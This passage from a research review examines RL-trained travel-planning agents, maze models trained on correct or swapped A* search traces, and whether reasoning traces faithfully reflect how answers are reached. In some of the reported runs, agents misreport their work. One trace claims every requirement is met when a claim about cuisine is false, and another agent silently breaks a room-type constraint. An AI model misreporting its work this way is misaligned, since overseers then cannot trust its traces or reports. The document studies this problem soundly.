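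The itinerary meets 11 of the 12 constraints that apply but still fails. Researchers report three measures of how well itineraries meet constraints. The micro rate is the share of individual constraints met. This itinerary meets 8 of 8 commonsense constraints and 3 of 4 hard constraints. The macro rate is the share of itineraries that meet every constraint of one type, and the final pass rate is the share that meet every constraint of both types. An agent that met each of 12 constraints 95% of the time, independently, would have a final pass rate of only 54%.

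Passing means only that an itinerary meets these constraints. For example, one itinerary that passed has the traveller check into a hotel in the evening after a flight that lands at 00:42.

The constraints also interact, so an early choice can make a later one impossible. In another run, two people from Milwaukee wanted to visit two cities in Michigan without flying, staying in private rooms that allowed parties. The agent chose Detroit and Grand Rapids, worked out the drives, and then looked for rooms. No private room in Grand Rapids both allowed parties and accepted such a short stay. The agent needed to choose another city, but it booked an entire house instead, which broke the room-type constraint. The conflict doesn't appear in its thoughts. Beresnev and colleagues trained their models to backtrack from this kind of late failure, but ordinary outcome rewards don't directly train a model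 to do this.

### Planner-R1 and the density of the reward

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 180 TravelPlanner requests. They used GRPO with eight attempts per request and no supervised warm start. Their reward is

r = S × (λ₁c + λ₂h + λ₃C + λ₄H + λ₅F).

S is 1 if the itinerary has the required format and 0 otherwise. The values c and h are the shares of commonsense and hard constraints, respectively, that it meets. C is 1 if it meets all the commonsense constraints, H is 1 if it meets all the hard ones, and F is 1 if it meets both sets.

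Setting all five weights to 1 gives a dense reward, with credit for every constraint. Setting the first two to 0 leaves credit only for complete categories, and keeping only λ₅ rewards nothing but a final pass. Zhu and colleagues also tried a curriculum that moved from dense to final-pass-only rewards during training. These are the average final pass rates on the 1,000 test requests, from five runs of 500 training steps each:

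| Reward | Reward for the Charleston itinerary | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Dense | 2.75 of 5 | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| By category | 1 of 3 | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Final pass only | 0 of 1 | 0.0% | 44.3% |
| Curriculum | – | 27.1% | 47.0% |

The smaller model needed the dense reward. Zhu and colleagues write that it "collapsed" in all five runs with the final-pass reward, but it may never have begun to learn. The untrained 8B model delivered no itineraries on the test requests, so the eight attempts in each group probably all received the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal.

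The 32B model started only slightly better, at 0.6%. If every attempt succeeded with that probability, about 95% of groups would contain no success. But each training step used 16 requests, so about three groups in every four steps would contain at least one success, which seems to have been enough.

The curriculum brought no measurable gain. The curriculum's lead over the other rewards for the 32B model is well within the variation between runs, with 95% confidence intervals of 7 to 14 points on either side of each average. The 8B model did worse with the curriculum than with the dense reward throughout.

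Zhu and colleagues argue that all these rewards have the same optimal policy. This is true of a perfect agent, since an itinerary that meets every constraint gets the maximum each time. But the rewards can rank imperfect agents differently. An agent that always made the Charleston mistake would average 2.75 with the dense reward and never pass. One that wrote a perfect itinerary half the time and malformed text otherwise would pass half the requests but average only 2.5.

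With longer training on the dense reward, the 32B model reached 56.9% and the 8B model 56.4%, a difference that was not significant. The 8B model needed about 3.5 times less computation to reach 90% of the 32B model's peak, counting only the computation for updating weights.

### Why GPT-5 scored 21%

GPT-5, with high reasoning effort but no training on the task, reached 21.2%. Zhu and colleagues describe their result as a 2.7-fold improvement over it. The difference comes from the commonsense constraints. GPT-5 met all of them in only 23.4% of cases, while the 32B versions of Planner-R1 did so in 69% to 79%. GPT-5 did better on the hard constraints, meeting all of them in 71.1% of cases, compared with 56.4% for the best version of Planner-R1 after 500 steps.

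GPT-5 was better at doing what the user asked but much worse at following rules it had not been given. Some of those failures would ruin a trip, such as an invented hotel or no journey home. Others, such as eating at the same restaurant twice, would not count as failures to many travellers. Planner-R1 learned the rules from its rewards while training on 180 requests.

The obvious control is to put the eight rules in GPT-5's prompt. Zhu and colleagues followed the leaderboard's rules and avoided prompt engineering, so they didn't run it. There is some evidence that adding the rules wouldn't close the gap. Wu and colleagues mentioned minimum stays in their prompt and told the agent to include every meal and not to invent details, though they asked for variety only vaguely. With that prompt, Kimi-K2.5, a large open model from 2026, still passed only 11.8% of requests.

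### Training after a warm start

Wu and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning. They had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, attempt 5,000 synthetic requests and kept the 1,198 successful runs mentioned above. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on these runs, they applied GRPO with 1,000 other synthetic requests. These are the final pass rates on the test set in percent:

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
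|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Supervised | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Then GRPO, dense reward | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Then GRPO, by category | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Then GRPO, final pass only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Then GRPO, curriculum | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

The 7B model's 62.8% appears to be the highest published final pass rate on this test for a language model that does its own searching and planning. The models it beat date from early 2026 or before, and newer frontier models may do better without any training on the task. Zhu and colleagues note that a system in which a language model translates the request for an external constraint solver did far better, reaching 93.9%.

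The choice of reward mattered much less with a warm start. Planner-R1's 8B model learned nothing from the final-pass reward, but with a warm start that reward worked even for a 1.5B model. After supervised training, the 1.5B model already passed 6.9% of requests, so about 44% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success if all requests were equally hard.

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need a curriculum, that large models need a dense reward, and that rewarding only the final pass is insufficient. Their table supports this only weakly. The curriculum came last for the 7B model. The final-pass reward trails the best alternative by 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points, and with 1,000 test requests a gap of about 2 points could easily be chance. They report one figure per setting without intervals, and the Planner-R1 runs varied by more than these gaps.

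The difficulty of the training requests had a larger effect. A 3B model passed 25.9% of the test when trained only on hard requests, which had several constraints each, 45.3% when trained only on easy ones, and 49.9% when trained on a mixture. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model succeeded on hard requests too rarely to learn much from them, and it also did worse on the commonsense constraints.

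### Splitting the trip into days

Another way to improve feasibility is to change how the agent works. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) introduces a system in which one copy of the model acts as a coordinator and gives each day a city and a rough budget. Other copies plan the days in parallel, each seeing only the search results for its own day. A conventional program, the monitor, adds up the spending and rejects any booking that would exceed the budget or repeat a restaurant. If a planner can't make its day work, it reports the problem and the coordinator tries again.

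Bui and colleagues compared HiMAP-Travel with their own version of DeepTravel, a 2025 method in which one agent plans the whole trip in sequence. Both used Qwen3-8B, GRPO, the same tools and the same 45 training requests. Over four runs, HiMAP-Travel averaged 52.65% on the test set and DeepTravel averaged 43.98%. DeepTravel's runs ranged from 32.5% to 50.4%, while HiMAP-Travel's barely differed. Bui and colleagues call their result the best to date, but Planner-R1 had already reached 56.9% with more training requests.

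In this comparison, HiMAP-Travel has a monitor that partially checks plans by refusing bad bookings, and DeepTravel does not. Without the monitor, HiMAP-Travel's score on the validation requests fell from 52.8% to 43.2%, slightly below DeepTravel's 45.6%. Removing the coordinator lowered it further, to 39.8%. HiMAP-Travel's advantage therefore seems to depend on both the division of labour and the monitor.

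Bui and colleagues attribute DeepTravel's failures to "constraint drift", meaning that the model pays less attention to the budget as search results and reasoning pile up. On five-day trips, DeepTravel was within budget 98% of the time on day 1 but only 42% on day 5. These figures don't establish that long traces cause drift. If the measure is cumulative, spending adds up over the trip, so the share of trips within budget can only fall, even if the model's attention never changes. The 42% is also hard to reconcile with the 12.5% budget-overflow rate reported for DeepTravel in the same analysis.

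The length of the text may still have mattered, simply because long trips might not fit in the context window. Bui and colleagues trained with a window of 8,192 tokens, while DeepTravel used about 12,300 tokens for a seven-day trip. If the same limit applied to both systems, a sequential agent would have lost part of its record on long trips, but the separate day planners would not have.

### Planning when the facts are already there

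One way to test whether reinforcement learning improves the planning itself is to remove the search. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) does this for requests from users of a travel-planning application by giving the model the available flights, hotels and attractions in its prompt. The model then writes the itinerary in a single turn.

An itinerary first has to pass checks on format, which include whether its names and times are accurate, and then checks on commonsense, such as opening hours and the order of events. Budget counts as a preference, so these results can't be compared with TravelPlanner's. Qu and colleagues report the commonsense rate only for itineraries that pass the format checks. Multiplying the two rates gives the percentage that pass both:

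| Method and model | Structured requests | Free-form requests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, Qwen3-8B | 25.8 | 22.4 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt, Qwen3-8B | 21.1 | 18.7 |
| Supervised, Qwen3-8B | 67.5 | 63.9 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-8B | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Direct, Qwen3-14B | 35.4 | 34.7 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt, Qwen3-14B | 25.7 | 32.2 |
| Supervised, Qwen3-14B | 77.3 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-14B | 80.3 | 70.9 |
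| Direct, GPT-5.4 | 75.6 | 70.4 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-5.4 | 75.0 | 66.2 |

Asking for reasoning lowered the share of feasible itineraries in all six comparisons, though only negligibly for GPT-5.4 on structured requests. For the Qwen models, most of the drop came from failed format checks. Longer answers may have given them more chances to break the format or get a name wrong.

Supervised training accounts for most of the improvement in the Qwen models. GRPO scored between 0.6 and 5.6 points higher than supervised training, with one run per method. Feasibility was highest for GPT-5.4 with LLM-Modulo, in which separate checkers criticise the plan and the model revises it. This combination passed 85.5% of structured and 82.1% of free-form requests but took over 100 seconds per itinerary, compared with about 15 seconds for the 14B model.

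### What the agents write between tool calls

Planner-R1's gains did not require long reasoning traces. Zhu and colleagues trained with Qwen3's thinking mode switched off, and the 8B model still went from 0% to 56.4%. They report that in pilot experiments, thinking made the runs longer without improving results, but they give no figures. The agents may still have written some text before their tool calls.

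Much of the early improvement came from learning to use the tools properly. The untrained models kept calling the calculator or the restaurant search until they reached the limit of 30 turns. After 100 training steps, a model could write a coherent itinerary, but it still broke some constraints. The 32B model also learned to look up the cities in a state before searching for flights. After several hundred steps, the remaining errors mostly involved constraints that require comparing options. Both models still went over budget, the larger one broke hotel rules, and the smaller one invented names.

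Tool use can't explain all the gains from training, because training also helped greatly in TripScore, where there are no tools. Planner-R1's training also doesn't seem to have made its models much better planners in general. On the trip-planning problems in NaturalPlan, another benchmark, which gives all the facts in the prompt, the 8B model scored 12.9% before training, 14.0% after 2,000 steps, and 10.7% after 3,000. The 32B model improved more, from 11.3% to 19.5%.

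Wu and colleagues' agents write a thought before every tool call because the required format includes one. In many of the thoughts from the published runs, the agent only states what it will search for next. One agent had to plan a trip from St. Petersburg to Appleton, Wisconsin, for $1,200. The flights cost $874, which left $326 for two nights and all meals. The first two hotels in the search results cost $932 and $666. The agent chose a hotel at $64 a night and three cheap restaurants, which brought the total to $1,045, and the itinerary passed. It never mentioned the $326 or compared hotels in its thoughts. Before writing the itinerary, it noted only that it had all the necessary information.

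The model may have calculated the remaining budget without writing it down, or it may have learned to pick cheap options whenever a request includes a budget. Either way, the trace doesn't contain the reasoning that kept the trip affordable.

The failed Charleston run has a much more thorough trace. Its last thought covers the flights, the smoking rule, the minimum stay, the four cuisines and the budget, and ends with the conclusion that the plan meets every requirement, but the claim about Chinese food is false. These runs show that a trace can mention a constraint that the plan breaks and omit one that the plan meets. Wu and colleagues chose the runs as illustrations, so they can't show how often either happens.

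An outcome reward does little to prevent either. If an agent writes "I have gathered all the necessary information" before good and bad itineraries alike, the positive and negative advantages roughly cancel out, and the sentence stays. When an itinerary passes, training makes everything in the run more likely, including any false claim in the itinerary. Wu and colleagues tracked how predictable the travel agents' outputs became during training, but not how long or accurate their thoughts were, so it is unclear whether the thoughts also got shorter, as the traces in *RAGEN*'s Sokoban experiments did.

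The large gains in feasibility therefore came from training on the reward, which taught the agents to use their tools, finish their itineraries and follow unwritten rules. How much the trace contributed is unknown. Wu and colleagues' 7B model wrote thoughts and beat Planner-R1, but it also had a different base model, a warm start and more training requests, and a separate model put its itineraries into the required format. A direct test would repeat their training with the thoughts removed from the 1,198 example runs and from the required format, and keep everything else the same.

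## Whether correct plans come from correct traces: the maze experiments

Travel-planning agents write their thoughts in ordinary English, which a program can't reliably check. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write out an A* search before solving mazes, so that a program could check the traces line by line. They measured how often valid plans came with valid traces, and tested what happened when they paired the mazes in the training data with traces from other mazes. The results below come from the paper's 2026 revision unless attributed to the 2025 version.

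### A* search on a small maze

A* is a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. It keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. For each cell n it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to n on the best route found so far, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance from n to the goal. Here the estimate is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. It can never be too high, which guarantees that A* finds a shortest path.

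At each step, A* takes the open cell with the lowest f, moves it to the closed list, and adds its free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it closes the goal. In this maze, S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall:

```
       x=0  x=1  x=2  x=3
y=0     .    S    #    .
y=1     .    .    .    G
```

The training traces have a "create" line for each cell that A* adds to the open list and a "close" line for each cell that it moves to the closed list. A line gives the cell's coordinates, then g and h, each marked with a "c":

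| Line of the trace | f | What A* does |
|---|---|---|
| close 1 0 c0 c3 | 3 | Explores the start |
| create 0 0 c1 c4 | 5 | Adds the cell to the left |
| create 1 1 c1 c2 | 3 | Adds the cell below |
| close 1 1 c1 c2 | 3 | Explores the cell below, since 3 is less than 5 |
| create 0 1 c2 c3 | 5 | Adds its left neighbour |
| create 2 1 c2 c1 | 3 | Adds its right neighbour |
| close 2 1 c2 c1 | 3 | Explores the right neighbour |
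| create 3 1 c3 c0 | 3 | Adds the goal |
| close 3 1 c3 c0 | 3 | Reaches the goal |

The plan is then "down, right, right".

The trace checker replays these lines on the real maze and keeps its own open and closed lists. It would report an error if the second line were "create 2 0 c1 c2", because that cell is a wall, or "close 2 1 c2 c1", because that cell is not yet on the open list. The checker also rejects lines it cannot parse, traces that never reach the goal, and traces whose search is legal but doesn't match the final plan. A single error makes the whole trace invalid, even if the plan that follows the trace is valid.

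### Training on another maze's search

All the mazes have 30 × 30 cells. Wilson's algorithm generates mazes without loops, where only one route connects any two cells. Searchformer-style mazes have walls placed at random on 30% to 50% of the cells, so they can have loops. They are named after Searchformer, a model from *Beyond A\** (2024). That paper introduced this kind of trace and found that models trained on search traces clearly outperformed those trained only on solutions.

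Valmeekam and colleagues used the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B but started from random weights, so the models knew nothing about mazes or language before training. With a vocabulary of just 944 tokens, each had about 380 million parameters. One model learned from 500,000 Wilson mazes with plans alone, another from the same mazes with correct A* traces before the plans. For a third, the experimenters swapped the traces at random between mazes, so that each maze kept its own correct plan but came with a search of an unrelated maze. These are the results on new Wilson mazes in percent:

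| Training data | Valid plans | Valid traces among the valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 10.0 | – |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 97.7 |
| Swapped traces | 83.3 | 0 |

The model trained on swapped traces learned to write a plausible search of a different maze and then a valid plan for the maze it was given. Its traces typically started from the wrong cell. In 59% of them the first error was closing a cell that was not on the open list, and in 31% it was entering a wall.

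The experimenters repeated the comparison with models trained on Searchformer-style mazes, then tested them on five types of maze. Kruskal and DFS mazes have no loops, while Drunkard's Walk produces caves with open chambers. The table gives the percentage of valid plans for two training runs with different random starting weights:

| Test mazes | Correct traces, run 1 | Swapped traces, run 1 | Correct traces, run 2 | Swapped traces, run 2 |
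|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchformer-style (familiar) | 56.2 | 89.1 | 64.9 | 86.8 |
| Drunkard's Walk | 62.1 | 95.4 | 66.3 | 87.8 |
| Kruskal | 44.6 | 51.0 | 44.3 | 54.9 |
| Wilson | 40.8 | 45.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| DFS | 19.9 | 29.0 | 20.6 | 30.7 |

Swapped traces did better in all ten comparisons. Swapping the traces in a different random order gave similar results.

However, the size and even the direction of the difference depend on the training. In the 2025 version, the model trained on correct traces from 500,000 Wilson mazes scored 31.9%, while the model trained on swapped traces scored 70.3%. That gap of 38.4 points shrank to 3.4 in the revision, where the models were trained for 250,000 steps instead of 200,000. With 50,000 Searchformer-style mazes, correct traces did better in the 2025 version, scoring 47.0% against 23.4% for swapped ones.

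The remaining 3.4-point difference on Wilson mazes is about two standard errors for a test of 1,000 mazes, not counting variation between training runs. In the 2025 version, a different way of shuffling the traces changed one swapped model's score by 10 points. The evidence that irrelevant traces are better than correct ones is therefore weak for Wilson mazes, but irrelevant traces are clearly far better than no traces.

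Models trained on Wilson mazes also had trouble with other types of maze. In the 2025 version, with 50,000 training mazes, the correct-trace model solved 30.8% of DFS mazes and 2.5% of Drunkard's Walk mazes, while the swapped-trace model solved 41.7% and 26.0%. Neither solved more than 0.2% of the Searchformer-style mazes.

### Valid plans given valid traces, and the reverse

Valmeekam and colleagues describe "a pronounced lack of correlation" between correct solutions and valid traces. That holds for the swapped models, whose traces are never valid, but the paper's figures show a strong correlation for models trained on correct traces.

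Their results list how many valid plans had valid traces, and the appendix lists the errors in all traces, including those before invalid plans. Together they give both conditional probabilities. For the first correct-trace model trained on Searchformer-style mazes, the 5,000 responses on the five test sets divide roughly as follows:

| | Trace without errors | Trace with an error |
|---|---|---|
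| Valid plan | 1,933 | 303 |
| Invalid plan | 53 | 2,711 |

Valid plans followed 97% of valid traces but only about 10% of traces with an error. Of the valid plans, 86% had valid traces. The checker's verdict on the trace alone would have correctly predicted the plan's validity in 93% of cases.

The 97% depends partly on how the checker defines a valid trace, because it counts a mismatch between trace and plan as an error in the trace. In 6.7% of responses, the search broke no rule but the plan didn't match it. If we count those traces as valid, the chance of a valid plan after a valid trace is between 83% and 96%. These mismatches are also the most direct evidence of unfaithfulness in the experiment, since the model wrote out a legal search and then gave a different plan.

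The correlation does not prove that the plans depended on the traces, since a model may fail at both on hard mazes and succeed at both on easy ones. Still, it means that a valid plan with an invalid trace was an exception for this model.

In the appendix, trace validity for the second training run appears much lower, at 42.6% of valid plans on Wilson mazes instead of 89.0%. The figures are probably mislabelled and are shares of all responses, not of valid plans. This would explain why the figure for each of the five maze types is slightly below the percentage of responses with valid plans. Dividing each figure by that percentage gives trace validity between 91% and 98%.

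### One wrong line in several hundred

An all-or-nothing measure counts a trace as invalid if even one line is wrong, so long traces are more likely to fail. A Wilson maze has 449 free cells, and A* can create and close each of them once, so a trace can have almost 900 lines. If errors were independent, 97.7% validity for a typical trace of 400 lines would mean about one wrong line in 17,000.

Valmeekam and colleagues also grouped mazes by difficulty in an experiment on trace length. In the hardest group, only 51.8% of valid plans had valid traces. If those traces were 900 lines long, that would mean about one wrong line in 1,400, so nearly every line could still have been correct. Greater length alone can't explain the drop, because at one error in 17,000 lines, 95% of traces that long would be valid. The model must have made errors more often on the hard mazes.

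The effect of a single error in a trace depends on where it occurs. If a model adds a wall cell to the open list in a dead end that it never explores, the trace is invalid but the path is unaffected. An error in a cell on the path to the goal is more serious. The published breakdown gives the type of the first error in each trace but not its position, so readers can't tell these cases apart.

Parsing errors were the most common type, occurring in 31% of all responses from the model analysed above and 36% from the one trained on Wilson mazes. The checker doesn't examine these traces further. Some may have been cut off when the model reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

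The revised list of errors omits one of the 2025 checker's rules, which rejected a trace if it closed a cell while another open cell had a lower f value. If the revised checker no longer enforces that rule, it accepts some searches that A* would not perform.

### GRPO can make traces worse

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO, sampling 16 attempts at a time. For the model trained on correct traces of Searchformer-style mazes, the share of valid plans on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%. The share of those valid plans that also had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

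Multiplying these figures shows that the share of all responses with both a valid trace and a valid plan fell from 45.6% before GRPO to 38.7% after it. The share with a valid plan but an invalid trace rose from 10.6% to 50.4%, so the net increase in valid plans came entirely from responses with invalid traces.

An outcome reward permits flawed traces, but that doesn't explain why the traces got worse. Before GRPO, error-free traces were followed by valid plans far more often than flawed ones were, so rewarding valid plans might be expected to make error-free traces more common. Over all five types of maze, parsing errors fell from 31% to 22%, while traces whose first error was closing a cell not on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. The model may have learned to leave out "create" lines, which would shorten the trace and help it finish within the token limit, but Valmeekam and colleagues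 don't test this explanation.

On Wilson mazes, GRPO raised the share of responses with an error-free trace from 42.6% to 47.8% over all five test sets. So outcome rewards don't always damage traces, and their effect seems to depend on what the model has already learned.

A further experiment supports this. The experimenters trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes in which only some of the traces were swapped, then applied GRPO. These are the results on Wilson mazes in percent:

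| Share of traces swapped | Valid plans, before and after GRPO | Valid traces among them, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 64.7 → 82.5 | 84.9 → 91.9 |
| One half | 61.8 → 87.9 | 81.2 → 73.6 |
| Three quarters | 60.0 → 91.2 | 30.3 → 13.2 |

Plans improved in every case, but traces improved only when most of the training traces had been correct. The model trained on the largest number of irrelevant traces ended up with the most valid plans, though each row reports a single run.

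Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) draw a different lesson from the mixtures in *Position*, which argues more broadly against treating traces as thoughts. They report that accuracy was high with fully correct or fully swapped traces and lower with mixtures of the two, and infer that models need a consistent pattern more than a meaningful one. But the dip may depend on which runs one compares. The three mixtures above scored 60% to 65% before GRPO, while the 2025 models trained on 50,000 entirely correct or entirely swapped traces scored 50.1% and 51.6%.

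### Long traces for easy mazes

If a model really searches in its trace, harder mazes should need longer traces. Valmeekam and colleagues found that trace length correlated with the work A* would need on familiar kinds of maze, but the correlation broke down on unfamiliar ones.

The clearest failure came on grids without a maze, where the start and goal lie in open space and a person sees the solution at once. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, a model trained on complex mazes often filled its entire context window with search and failed to solve the problem.

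This is good evidence that a long trace doesn't necessarily mean a hard problem. The implications for familiar mazes are less clear, because an open grid is unlike anything in the training data and the model may not have learned how to handle one. An open grid also isn't always trivial for A*, because every cell in the rectangle between start and goal has the same f value, and an implementation that breaks ties badly may explore most of them.

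### What an irrelevant trace could supply

Something about the swapped traces raised plan validity from 10.0% to 83.3%. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of a trace T′ as a learned addition to the problem statement T, one that makes success more likely:

P(success | T and T′) > P(success | T).

This describes the effect but doesn't explain it, and it would be equally true if the model used the trace as a real search. At least two explanations are more specific.

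The extra tokens may simply give the model more computation. The hidden states at those tokens can contain information about the real maze even if the tokens describe another one. If so, the model needs to write some trace before each plan, but the content of the trace is unimportant.

Alternatively, the benefit may come from training on traces. A plan is a short list of moves, while a trace adds hundreds of lines about cells, neighbours and distances. These details are the same in every maze of the same size, so a trace from the wrong maze can still teach the model how the grid works. The model might then plan better even without writing a trace.

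One could test this by having the swapped-trace model write its plan with no trace, or after the same fixed trace every time. If it still solved most mazes with no trace, the benefit would have come from training. If it needed the fixed trace, the extra tokens would be helping.

Neither explanation establishes whether the correct-trace model uses its own traces. The swap compares separately trained models, so it shows that a model can learn to solve mazes without a relevant trace. A model trained on correct traces may still have learned to rely on them, and altering its traces could reveal whether it does.

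In the 2025 version, Valmeekam and colleagues also tested Sokoban puzzles with longer solutions than the training average, and both models with traces did much worse than the plans-only model. The plans-only model solved 18.1% of the puzzles, the correct-trace model 1.1% and the swapped-trace model 2.3%. The researchers take this as further evidence that correct traces are no better than swapped ones.

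### A pretrained model that needs no trace

The solution-only score of 10.0% might suggest that these mazes require a trace. A test with Qwen3-8B, a much larger pretrained model, shows otherwise. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces written as English sentences. These are the percentages of valid plans:

| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
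|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Plans only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Valmeekam and colleagues say these preliminary results suggest that their findings extend to pretrained models, because fine-tuning on swapped traces greatly improved on the untuned model. But fine-tuning on plans alone improved on it by as much or more on four of the five types. Compared with plans alone, swapped traces brought no notable gain, and on Drunkard's Walk they lowered the score by 23 points.

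Correct traces, by contrast, raised the score on DFS mazes from 78.2% to 99.3%, and every valid plan there came with a valid trace. On Drunkard's Walk, where correct traces didn't help, only 33.7% of valid plans came with a valid trace. So the pretrained model did best on unfamiliar mazes when it could still carry out the search correctly, as one would expect if the content of the trace mattered.

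The published example of a correct trace for this test runs backwards, from the goal to the start, and gives the start an h value of 24 when the correct distance is 16. It may be only a rough illustration. If the training traces also ran backwards, the model could not have been running A* step by step, because each line would depend on results that came later.

### When the answer depends on earlier steps

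The small models may have solved mazes without a relevant trace because the task doesn't need one. If so, swapped traces should fail on problems where each step depends on the last. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on generated school arithmetic problems. These aren't planning problems, but a program can check every step. Some of the same researchers worked on the maze experiments.

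A typical problem defines one quantity in terms of another, such as the number of manatees in a salt marsh, and the trace calculates them in order. The models have 124 million parameters and trained from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. These are the percentages of correct answers by number of operations:

| Training traces | 1–15 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
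| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| Shuffled words in 10% of sentences | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| Shuffled words in 30% of sentences | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |

Easy problems account for most of the 81.7% average with swapped traces, which is similar to the maze result. The model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations. With 15 operations it was right 19.9% of the time, compared with about 15% for always answering zero. Irrelevant traces therefore did not replace the calculation once it became long, even on familiar problems.

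A model can answer accurately even when its traces fail the checker. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces in which the words of a tenth of the sentences were jumbled. None of its traces passed the checker, but its answers were as good as those of the model trained on clean traces, probably because most sentences were intact and the traces still contained the information the model needed. Jumbling three times as many sentences nearly halved accuracy at 20 operations.

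Even for the model trained on clean traces, 31.6% of correct answers on the hardest problems followed an invalid trace. In more than half of those traces, the sentences and arithmetic were fine, but a step used the wrong quantity. The checker rejects such a step even if the wrong quantity happens to equal the right one and the result is therefore correct. As in the mazes, mismatches between trace validity and answer correctness occurred mainly on problems harder than the ones in training.

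Insufficient training might also cause mismatches between traces and answers. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, an independent group (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch on tasks such as sorting and chains of lookups. Early in training, the models often gave correct answers after traces that skipped or contradicted steps. Later, their traces and answers became consistent. The maze model trained on correct traces changed in a similar way between the two versions of *Beyond Semantics*. The share of its plans that were valid rose from 31.9% to 79.9%, and the share of those valid plans that had valid traces rose from 79.0% to 97.7%.

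More training doesn't remove every mismatch, though. In one of Pengmei and colleagues' tasks, the model had to find the one item that met several conditions. With two conditions and unfamiliar items, 93% of the intermediate steps were correct, but only 1% of the final answers were.

### From A* traces to ordinary language

Large reasoning models start from ordinary text, and reinforcement learning then favours whatever traces tend to precede correct answers. They don't usually learn their traces by copying a search algorithm, so they can develop traces that help them. The small maze models had to imitate A* whether or not doing so helped. Perhaps they did well with swapped traces partly because executing A* over hundreds of lines was hard for them. The larger Qwen3-8B, which could execute A* almost perfectly on some mazes, benefited from correct traces.

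Training on flawed traces can also help pretrained models. Kambhampati and colleagues report that in question answering, fine-tuning on incorrect traces with correct answers outperformed fine-tuning on correct traces. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters improved at mathematics and programming after training on stronger models' traces, all of which ended in a wrong answer. The study suggests that these traces resembled the writing style of the models being trained and that many of the steps were still valid.

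Giving a model a partly wrong trace for the right problem is a much milder change than swapping in a trace from a different problem. *Dualformer* (2024) also made a milder change when it trained maze models on A* traces with random steps missing. Kambhampati and colleagues count it as evidence that wrong traces can help, but the remaining steps still described the right maze. Of these experiments, only those with swapped traces completely remove the connection to the problem, and their large benefit has so far appeared in small maze models trained from scratch, not in the pretrained model.

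## What the traces of large reasoning models show on planning puzzles

Large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write their traces in loose prose, unlike the maze models, which used a fixed notation that a program could check line by line. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), the position paper that also discussed the maze results, gives an example in which R1 writes pages about one small planning problem. The text is full of "hmm" and "wait", half-finished plans and restated rules.

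Reasoning traces are hard for a program to parse, and it isn't obvious what should count as an error in them. For example, a model that writes down an illegal action and then rejects it is reasoning soundly. Kambhampati and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show the raw traces of their frontier models, so most research on raw traces uses open models or older commercial ones.

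### Checking the plans inside a trace

One solution is to skip the prose and check only the complete plans that appear in it. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, did this with four puzzles whose size they could vary:

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 moves |
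| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers that can only slide or jump forwards | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across; no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for N = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rebuild two stacks of blocks as one stack in a given order | Roughly proportional to N |

The prompt told the model to write out the full list of moves whenever it explored a possible solution. A program then searched the trace and the answer for these lists, using text patterns such as "moves =", and discarded exact repeats. A simulator ran each remaining list from the starting position and recorded whether the list reached the goal and, if not, which move failed first.

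This method checks candidate plans but not reasoning. If the model writes "this leaves the actor alone with a rival agent", the program does not check whether that is true.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write a long trace. They analysed 25 responses per model for each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. The models without thinking did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, thinking helped on medium ones, and every model scored close to zero on the largest. Traces grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but shortened again near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though most were far below the token limit.

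### Where correct solutions appear

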